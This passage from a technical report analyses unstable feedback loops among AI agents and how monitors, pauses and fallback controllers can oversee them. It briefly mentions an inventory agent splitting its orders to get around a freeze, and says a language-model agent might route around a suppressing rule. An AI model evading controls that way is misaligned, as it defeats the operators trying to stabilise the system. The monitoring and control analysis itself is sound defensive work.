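For λ = 0.2, the ratio is 1.4 if deliveries arrive at once, 2.6 if they take two weeks and 3.3 if they take three. Yet the rule is stable, because the effect of a single unusual order on the forecasts gradually fades. A ratio above 1 is therefore evidence of amplification along the chain but not of an unstable loop.

### Language models in the beer game

*Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) proposed having language-model agents negotiate with their neighbours so that companies could agree on order quantities and avoid such swings. In a simulated supply chain, software tools helped in some situations and more elaborate communication helped in others.

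In Long and colleagues' basic setup, four copies of one model each run a stage for 25 weeks without negotiating. The researchers repeated the same game 30 times.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
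| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

In a 20-week version of the game, the best setup's costs were 80 percent lower than the average for 11 student teams, but a few teams with very high costs raised that average. GPT-5 mini's cost of 2,142 was lower than the students' average of 3,207 but higher than their median of 1,735.

To find the source of the variation, Long and colleagues kept customer demand at 4 cases a week in every run. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more at the higher stages and in later weeks. So random differences between a model's answers are enough to start large swings.

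The researchers drew 10 or 100 answers for each decision and used the most common one, but the runs differed as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a stable way of ordering and overreact to unfilled orders or neglect the beer already on its way.

A training experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained one Qwen-3 4B model on experience from all four stages of simulated games, then ran a separate copy at each stage. The average cost fell by 40 percent and the relative variation halved, although the delays stayed the same. Poor decisions therefore caused much of the instability. The delays may still have contributed, because the trained agents may have learned to allow for them.

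Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, and these models did worse than untrained ones. They attribute this to the lack of a system-wide goal. But their main results for the shared model also come from rewards based on each stage's own costs, so the two methods seem to differ mainly in whether the stages pooled their experience. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about conflicting goals.

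The spending limit, which needs no training, capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. This stopped the largest panic orders. Setting such a limit requires a good demand forecast, and if demand really did surge, the limit could prevent an agent from buying what customers need.

In another variant, every agent learned the current customer demand, which lowered costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. This is the closest the study comes to changing a delay. Normally, news of a change in demand takes three weeks to reach the factory, because each order takes a week to reach the next stage. But the variant also made the agents' information more accurate, so we can't tell how much of the savings came from getting it sooner.

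### Four models and one energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether language models would preserve an energy reserve they all depended on. Each run had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Every agent had 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needed 10 at night, so together they were 11 kilowatt-hours short in each round. They could draw on the reserve, contribute to it, store energy privately or switch off some of their demand.

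Each agent knew the level of the reserve but not what the other agents did. Each was told to maintain its own supply until the run ended, but not when that would be. The agents were also told that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but were not asked to preserve it.

With a reserve level *S* and a capacity *K*, the reserve refills each round by

*r* · *S* · (1 − *S*/*K*).

The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. Below that level, a smaller reserve refills more slowly, so a shortage reinforces itself. In the main experiment, the researchers changed only the refill rate *r*. The table gives the average share by which the reserve fell short of the half-full level over 24 rounds, with ten runs for each figure.

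| Greatest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

At the lowest refill rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. In the first two rows, which serve as controls, agents given the same instructions didn't drain a reserve that could meet their needs.

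This failure comes mainly from how the reserve refills, and it can happen even if the agents don't react to each other. If they had withdrawn 11 kilowatt-hours in every round, the slowest-refilling reserve would have been empty by about round 10. This rough calculation leaves out wear and any energy in private batteries at the start. The models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so they may have been somewhat more careful than a fixed rule.

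Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how self-interested agents would behave if they valued later rounds less. With a discount factor of 0.95, supply ten rounds later counts about 60 percent as much as supply now, and these agents preserve the reserve. With a factor of 0.90, that supply counts about 35 percent as much, and they drain the reserve about as far as the language models did. So conflicting goals alone don't make depletion inevitable in this model.

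The similarity to impatient agents doesn't show that the language models had short planning horizons. The discount factor existed only in the calculation, and the researchers never varied how far ahead the models planned. They acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of the refill or failed coordination could each produce the same result.

More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 percent but didn't significantly change the results of the other two models. A useful further control would be to have one copy of the model decide for all four users. If that copy also emptied the reserve, conflicting goals could not be the cause.

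### Language models on a ring road

In a 2008 experiment, 22 people drove around a 230-metre circular track, and stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) recreated the experiment in a simulation with the language model GLM-4-Flash driving. Every half second of simulated time, the model received a car's speed, its distance from the car ahead, the difference between their speeds, and the last 5 seconds of these figures. The model then chose how much the car should speed up or slow down, and a separate safety program could override that choice.

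With a standard driving rule in every car, the traffic settled at 7.81 metres per second. With the language model in every car, the average speed was 5.44 metres per second, and waves passed around the ring. Speeds still had a standard deviation of about 2 metres per second in the last 90 seconds of each 300-second run, so the oscillation was sustained rather than a start-up effect.

The table gives the standard deviation over whole runs. Qi and Guan used three random starting points for each condition.

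| Cars | Standard deviation of speed, m/s |
|---|---|
| Language model | 2.12 |
| Language model, least random setting | 1.97 |
| Standard rule | below 0.001 |
| Standard rule with random accelerations | 0.157 |
| Standard rule with random accelerations that persist for a while | 0.366 |
| Standard rule with different settings in each car | below 0.001 |
| Standard rule with a delay of 0.5 seconds | below 0.001 |
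| Another driving rule, worst run | 0.035 |

Qi and Guan conclude that neither randomness nor delay explains the waves. However, the delay test delayed the standard rule, not the language model, so it can't show how the model's response would change with a shorter or longer delay.

The delay test may also have run without anything to disturb the cars. According to the paper, every car received small random accelerations, which by its own measurements should make speeds vary by about 0.035 metres per second, but speeds in the delay test varied by less than 0.001. Identical cars that start evenly spaced and at the same speed can stay that way even if a slight push would start a wave.

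The test of the model's randomness is also less conclusive than it looks. In a limit cycle, the size of the swings depends on how the cars respond and what limits the swings' growth, and hardly at all on the disturbance that starts them. A less random model could therefore start waves of the same size.

Qi and Guan attribute the waves to the model's inconsistent choices in similar situations. In one example, three cars were travelling at 8.3 metres per second, each about 5 metres behind the car ahead. The model slowed two of them slightly and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap. This suggests that the individual decisions were poor, although the model's explanations all mentioned keeping a comfortable or safe distance.

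Language-model cars did not stabilise the traffic in these tests. With two of them among 22 cars, the average speed was slightly higher than with none, but speeds varied more. With four, jams formed in 3 of 10 runs, with five in 6 of 11, and with six in all 10. Three runs with four language-model cars would have a 34 percent chance of showing no jam. More space helped. Ten cars on the same ring flowed freely even when the language model drove all of them.

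The experiment also leaves out the model's real response time, because the simulated traffic stood still during each call. A run of 13,200 calls, with three in progress at once, took an estimated 10 to 15 hours, or about 8 to 12 seconds per call. A car at the starting speed would travel 70 to 100 metres in that time.

### Competing for limited capacity

In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource. Only one or two units are available, and any further request causes an overload. The agents can't communicate, but they know how many requests there were in the last five to ten rounds.

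With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused an overload in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent decided by tossing a coin, overloads would occur in 31.25 percent of rounds.

Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar models drawing the same conclusion from the same history and so acting together. This could create a loop with a delay of one round, in which all the agents stay away after an overload and return after a quiet round. But perfect alternation would cause an overload in only 50 percent of rounds, and the larger models requested too much in 72.5 percent.

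The scoring rule partly explains this. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and there is no overload, or if it stays away during an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. Suppose each of the other three agents decides by tossing a coin. Requesting then gains a point if at most one of them also requests, which happens half the time. Staying away gains a point only if all three request, which happens one time in eight. Each agent therefore has a reason to request more than half the time.

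If all four agents request with the same probability, requesting and not requesting become equally good for each agent when that probability is about 65 percent. Overloads then occur in 57 percent of rounds, close to the smaller models' result. The coin-toss baseline is safer for the system, but a self-interested agent would not stick to it. A version of the test that rewarded all agents for avoiding both overload and waste would show how much of the problem comes from the agents' goals.

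Instructions also had a large effect. With three agents and one unit, groups of cautious agents caused an overload in 25 percent of rounds, while groups of optimistic agents did so in 89 percent. Mori and Johnson warn that such differences may partly explain their results comparing large and small models, because the 43 runs varied several factors at once.

### Isolating delay and planning horizon

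None of the four experiments changes the delay for language-model agents while keeping everything else the same, and none varies how far ahead the agents plan.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Loop delay | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer game | model, information, spending limit, training | not varied separately | not varied |
| Energy reserve | refill rate, demand, reasoning effort | not varied | discounting varied only in the calculation |
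| Ring road | number of language-model cars, space, randomness | varied only for rule-based cars | not varied |
| Limited capacity | model, instructions, randomness | not varied | not varied |

The beer game could fill this gap with few changes. A team could keep the model and its goals the same but vary the time orders take to arrive between two, three, four and six weeks, stating the true delay in the instructions. As a check, the team could also run a simple rule in the same game. A retailer that corrects half of each shortage and ignores the beer on its way should, according to the delay bound, settle if orders take three weeks but not if they take four.

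In a second series, the team could instruct the agents to minimise their costs over the next 2, 8 or 25 weeks, first with the same horizon at every stage and then with different ones. A model may not plan 25 weeks ahead even when instructed to, so the team could check by announcing a rise in demand several weeks in advance and recording when each agent begins to prepare. In a third series, the factory could decide every four weeks while the retailer continued to decide weekly, which would test a slow agent upstream of a fast one.

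Combining four delays with three horizons gives 12 settings. With 30 runs of 25 weeks per setting, the four agents would make 36,000 decisions in total, fewer than the 39,600 that Qi and Guan needed for three runs with a language model in every car.

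## Watching a running system and pausing it

Joint tests cover only the loads and combinations of agents that a team thought to try, so a running system also needs a monitor, a program that checks the shared state and the agents' actions for signs of an unstable loop. The team also needs to decide in advance what happens when the monitor finds one.

### Signs of an unstable loop

| Sign | Example | Harmless explanation |
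|---|---|---|
| One quantity keeps reversing | the fixer moves the website's waiting limit between 10 and 60 seconds | demand itself goes up and down |
| The swings grow | the shelf is 100 items short, then 200 over, then 400 short | demand is becoming less steady |
| Actions cancel each other | one agent raises a quota while another lowers the cap | the agents are responding to different events |
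| Messages increase but the shared state stays the same | a reviewer and a writer keep exchanging comments | the agents are preparing one large change |

Two agents can cancel out each other's actions without either one reversing a setting. If one agent only raises a quota and another only lowers the cap, both settings change steadily, but the users' share of the capacity may hardly change. The monitor should therefore record that share as well as the two settings.

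A team that monitors message counts has to define which changes qualify as progress. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent had to log each check in the file it was checking, so every check changed the file. A monitor that treated any file change as progress would never have raised an alarm about that agent.

A quantity that keeps rising or falling until it reaches its limit may show none of these signs. The data-centre budget doubled in six hours without ever falling. To catch this, the monitor needs a separate alarm that sounds when a quantity changes several times in the same direction while user demand stays the same.

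### A reversal alarm and its mistakes

Suppose an alarm counts a reversal whenever the hourly server budget changes direction. It ignores changes of fewer than 20 servers and goes off at the fourth reversal within eight hours. The table shows three possible series of budgets.

| Hour | Unstable loop | Alternating demand | Slow oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
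| 2 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 935 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,138, alarm | 1,100, alarm | 1,100 |

The first alarm is correct, since each change is 1.5 times as large as the one before. The second is false, since the planner is providing the 100 extra servers that a large job needs every other hour. The team could tell the two cases apart by comparing the budget with the number of jobs that users submit. The number of busy servers wouldn't help, because it depends on the budget.

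In the third series, the budget falls to 700 by hour 9, then climbs back to 1,300 by hour 15. It keeps reversing every six hours, which is too infrequent to set off the alarm. An alarm with a 24-hour window would catch this oscillation at hour 22. But it would also go off every day at a service that is busy in the morning and again in the evening, because two daily peaks produce four reversals.

The loop delay gives a better starting point for the window length. At the stability limit, the simple correction with delay *d* from the section on predicting stability has the exact solution *x*(*t*) = cos(π*t*/(2*d*+1)). The quantity then reverses every 2*d*+1 decisions, so a window of 6*d*+4 decisions can hold four reversals. For the buying agent that checks the shelf every morning, *d* = 2, so the window is 16 days.

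Waiting for four reversals can let a large shortage develop. If that agent orders the whole shortage every morning, the fourth reversal appears on day 21, one day after the shelf was 1,400 items short. An alarm for growing swings could go off on day 12, when the second peak turns out to be twice the first, but it would raise more false alarms. Even three swings of random size come in rising order one time in six.

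### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On that afternoon, trading programs drove down US share prices within minutes, and prices began to recover just after a five-second pause. The programs followed fixed rules and were not language models.

The crash began with the E-mini, a contract on the future value of the S&P 500 share index, which traders buy and sell electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had their staffs investigate. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), share indices were already down more than 4 percent that day when they fell by another 5 to 6 percent in minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the staffs' sequence of events at length:

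| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses E-mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises and soon begins to rise. |
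| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price. |

The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, according to the official report, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). They also passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more, according to the summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

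This "hot potato" trading created a feedback loop. Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that it inflated trading volume, which led the selling program to sell faster. The program made the same mistake as the data-centre planner. It treated volume as a measure of what the market could absorb, even though its own selling had produced part of that volume.

A simple model shows how strong the loop could be. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to *m* further trades among the fast traders within a minute, and other trading has a constant volume *B*. The number of contracts the program sells per minute is then

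*S*ₙ₊₁ = 0.09 · (*B* + (1 + *m*) · *S*ₙ).

The loop gain is 0.09 · (1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of further trades per contract. If *m* is 5, the gain is 0.54 and sales settle at about twice the rate they would reach without the extra trades. If *m* is above roughly 10, the gain exceeds 1 and sales keep accelerating. The published figures don't include *m*, so this calculation can't show whether the real loop was unstable.

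### The dispute over the cause

The official account of the flash crash starts with one large sale when traders were already nervous. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) stressed that "there was no one culprit", since worries about Europe had unsettled the markets and buyers were already scarce. The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) questions whether one such order explains the crash at all.

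According to the trade publication FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the seller argued that the E-mini rose during its trade. This is partly true, since FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. If it completed the order, it sold about 40,000 contracts in the last six minutes, two and a half times its rate during the fall. The program's heavy selling therefore did not always push the price down, but it could still have done so at 2:40, when there were fewer buyers.

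The role of the fast traders is also disputed. Kyle argues that they held too few contracts to cause or prevent the crash, although they first slowed the fall by buying and later worsened it by selling. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trading account in the E-mini over four days. The accounts they classified as intermediaries, both fast and slower, never held more than 6,000 contracts net, compared with the 75,000 on sale. They also found that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. A monitor looking for programs that had started behaving unusually would not have flagged the fast traders.

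### What the five-second pause shows

The exchange's safeguard, Stop Logic, is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order tells a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. For the E-mini, Stop Logic paused trading when these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

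In slides prepared that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the rebound from this pause. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, and because the seller remained active, the recovery can't be explained by the selling program stopping. But we don't know what would have happened without the pause. The time to enter new orders, the auction and the low price itself could each have brought back buyers, and we can't separate their effects from a single event.

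The pause also covered only one market. Shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the E-mini turned upwards, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in these shares, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other venues, which may have had even fewer buyers. CME Group has an interest in presenting its own pause favourably, but a local pause could plausibly do harm in this way.

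In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that addressed this gap. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A committee advising both regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in May but might be too short after major news (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

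The right length for a pause depends on how fast the agents act. A program that decides every millisecond misses 5,000 decisions during a five-second pause. A language model that needs 20 seconds to answer could read the state before that pause and submit its action afterwards, unaffected by it. The orchestrator should therefore discard any proposed action based on a reading from before the pause.

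### Choosing a response

A team has several ways to intervene, and each can make matters worse.

| Response | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all agents | the cause is unknown and the outside world can wait | work or demand keeps arriving |
| Freeze one quantity | agents keep reversing a single setting | the frozen value is bad, or agents turn to another setting |
| Slow one agent | it acts before its last action has shown an effect | the change adds delay, or an urgent action comes too late |
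| Hand over to a simple controller | a reliable rule exists for the situation | the switch comes too late, or control keeps switching back and forth |

Chatzimiltis and colleagues' stadium simulation had 279 requests per second. At that rate, stopping all agents for 30 seconds would leave more than 8,000 requests waiting if nothing else handled them, not counting retries from phones.

Freezing a quantity means choosing a value to hold it at. If the shop freezes a kettle at its sale price, the buying agent keeps ordering for demand that exists only at that price. The last price at which both sales and stock were steady would be safer than the price when the alarm went off. Even then, agents may get around the freeze, as the inventory agent did when it split its orders.

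Slowing an agent down helps only if the agent makes decisions less often. Suppose an agent corrects 80 percent of a deviation every minute, and each correction takes two minutes to show its full effect. Then *d* = 1 and the stability limit is 1, so the loop settles because 0.8 is below the limit. If a safety rule delays every action by one minute while the agent keeps deciding every minute, *d* rises to 2 and the limit falls to 0.618, so the swings grow. If the agent instead decided every two minutes without the added delay, each correction would take full effect before the next decision.

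The last response in the table is known as the Simplex architecture. As Belter and Głąbowski describe it, engineers pair an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller, which can take over when the advanced one behaves unsafely. Ideally, the engineers have proved that the safety controller keeps the system within its limits from any state in which it might take over.

Suppose the shop's warehouse holds 1,000 items. The buying agent may order up to 100 a day, and deliveries take three days. The simple controller orders nothing while stock is above its target, but up to 300 items may already be on their way when it takes over. It therefore has to take over by the time stock reaches 700, in case nothing sells. If it took over at 900, up to 200 items could arrive with no space for them.

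The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If a second buying agent uses the same warehouse, up to 600 items may be on their way, and pausing at 700 is too late. Belter and Głąbowski note that mobile networks add several areas of control and changing dependencies between controllers, so a proof for one controller doesn't automatically apply there.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If the buying agent regains control as soon as stock falls below 700, it may fill the warehouse again, and control will keep switching. The monitor could wait until stock falls to, say, 500, and require a minimum time between switches, like an arbiter's dwell time.

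### The monitor as another feedback loop

A monitor that only notifies people leaves the response to them. If a monitor instead tightens the rules by itself, it becomes part of a feedback loop, because the agents change their behaviour and this changes what the monitor measures next. The cash-flow agent in the retail example was part of such a loop.

*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) simulates a loop of this kind. The monitor estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far an agent's recent behaviour has drifted from the behaviour approved at the start. Once the estimate reaches 0.20, the system suppresses risky actions in proportion to it. Over 10 simulated traces of 1,000 steps each, long-run drift averaged 0.128 with this feedback and 0.419 without it.

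Fernandez also proves that drift settles near a fixed level under certain assumptions. In simplified form, the drift *D* develops as

*D*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *K* · η) · *D*ₙ + ε,

where *K* and η describe how strongly the system responds and ε is the largest systematic error in the estimate. The simulation uses 0.5 for both *K* and η, so the factor should be 0.75, but Fernandez gives 0.70. The paper also reports that drift with feedback was 0.31 times as large as without, and treats this as close to the square of the factor. The square is 0.49 for the printed factor and 0.56 for the corrected one. The simulation therefore shows less drift with feedback, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

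The proof includes no delay. A factor of 0.75 means each step removes a quarter of the drift, which is the simple correction with *k* = 0.25 and *d* = 0. By the delay formula, the same correction still settles at *d* = 5, where the limit on *k* is 0.285, but not at *d* = 6, where the limit is 0.241. At *d* = 6, the monitor would tighten and loosen the rules in growing swings until something limited them. Some delay is likely in practice because the design estimates drift from a series of past requests.

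A simulation like this can show that the parts of a design work together and that the loop settles under the simulated conditions. It can also reveal a fault if the loop doesn't settle. It can't show that real agents drift in the same way or respond to the rules as the simulated ones do. For example, a language-model agent might find a way around a rule that suppresses an action.

The monitor can also misclassify a change in an agent's workload as a change in the agent. Fernandez shows that an agent given more turns than usual may meet unfamiliar situations and act differently in them, so its measured drift rises even though the agent hasn't changed. If the monitor then restricted the agent, the restriction would target the agent when the fault lies in how the system shares out turns.

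An agent that gets fewer turns poses the opposite problem, because the monitor has less data on it. If one of four agents has its share of turns cut from 25 to 5 percent, Fernandez's formula implies that real drift takes five times as long to detect. Slowing an agent can therefore make it harder to tell when the agent can safely speed up again.

### Systems that no one orchestrates

All these responses require someone with the authority to carry them out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their report for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share.

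| Tier | Who sets common rules | Who could stop an unstable loop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation that governs every agent | that organisation |
| Federated governance | several organisations, through an agreement or a shared platform | the platform's operator for the shared part, and each organisation for its own agents |
| Open environments | no central authority, only voluntary standards | each organisation for its own agents, but nobody for the whole |

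A system can move to another tier without anyone deciding to move it. For example, if a company builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer then sends their own agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the exchange.

Reid and colleagues give an example of unstable feedback in the federated tier. Many consumers use agents to find the cheapest insurance or energy contract, and only a few companies sell these contracts. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents move to the next seller.

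Suppose that in every round all buyers choose the cheapest of three sellers. The chosen seller then raises its price by $4, and the other two each lower theirs by $2.

| Round | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Buyers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98 | $100 | $102 | A |
| 2 | $102 | $98 | $100 | B |
| 3 | $100 | $102 | $98 | C |
| 4 | $98 | $100 | $102 | A |

The prices repeat every three rounds. Every buyer's agent finds a saving each time, and each seller sees its customers leave and come back. Someone has to combine the data from all three sellers to recognise the cycle.

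Reid and colleagues suggest two controls for the operator of the shared platform. One is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The delay is meant to dampen the feedback loop and would give sellers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. The other is monitoring across marketplaces, with circuit breakers that limit or pause transactions when too many agents move together.

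The delay could make the price swings larger. If the buyers in the table still choose the cheapest seller every round but each switch takes effect one round later, prices end up swinging between $94 and $106 instead of between $98 and $102, because the agents keep choosing a seller whose price is about to rise. The delay would still give people time to step in, but limiting how often each agent may switch would do more to stabilize the loop. Spreading the switches over time, so that the agents don't all move in the same round, would also help.

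The operator of a marketplace can monitor only the switches that pass through it. If the agents compare prices on the insurers' own websites instead, they may have no shared operator, which would put this example in the open tier. In 2010, stock market regulators could impose a common halt on every exchange. Reid and colleagues find no body that could halt agents across platforms in open environments, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt.

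An organisation can still set hard limits on how often its own agents act and use tools, and on how much they spend, though Reid and colleagues caution that the thresholds are difficult to choose. It can also withdraw its agents altogether, but if they make up 5 percent of the buyers, the other 95 percent will keep switching.

The buyer example is hypothetical, and its main real precedent in the report is the flash crash. Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents. They also say consumer agents are only starting to appear among the users of companies' services. There may therefore still be time to agree on common halts before many buyers use agents, but no standards body had yet brought the operators together to do so.
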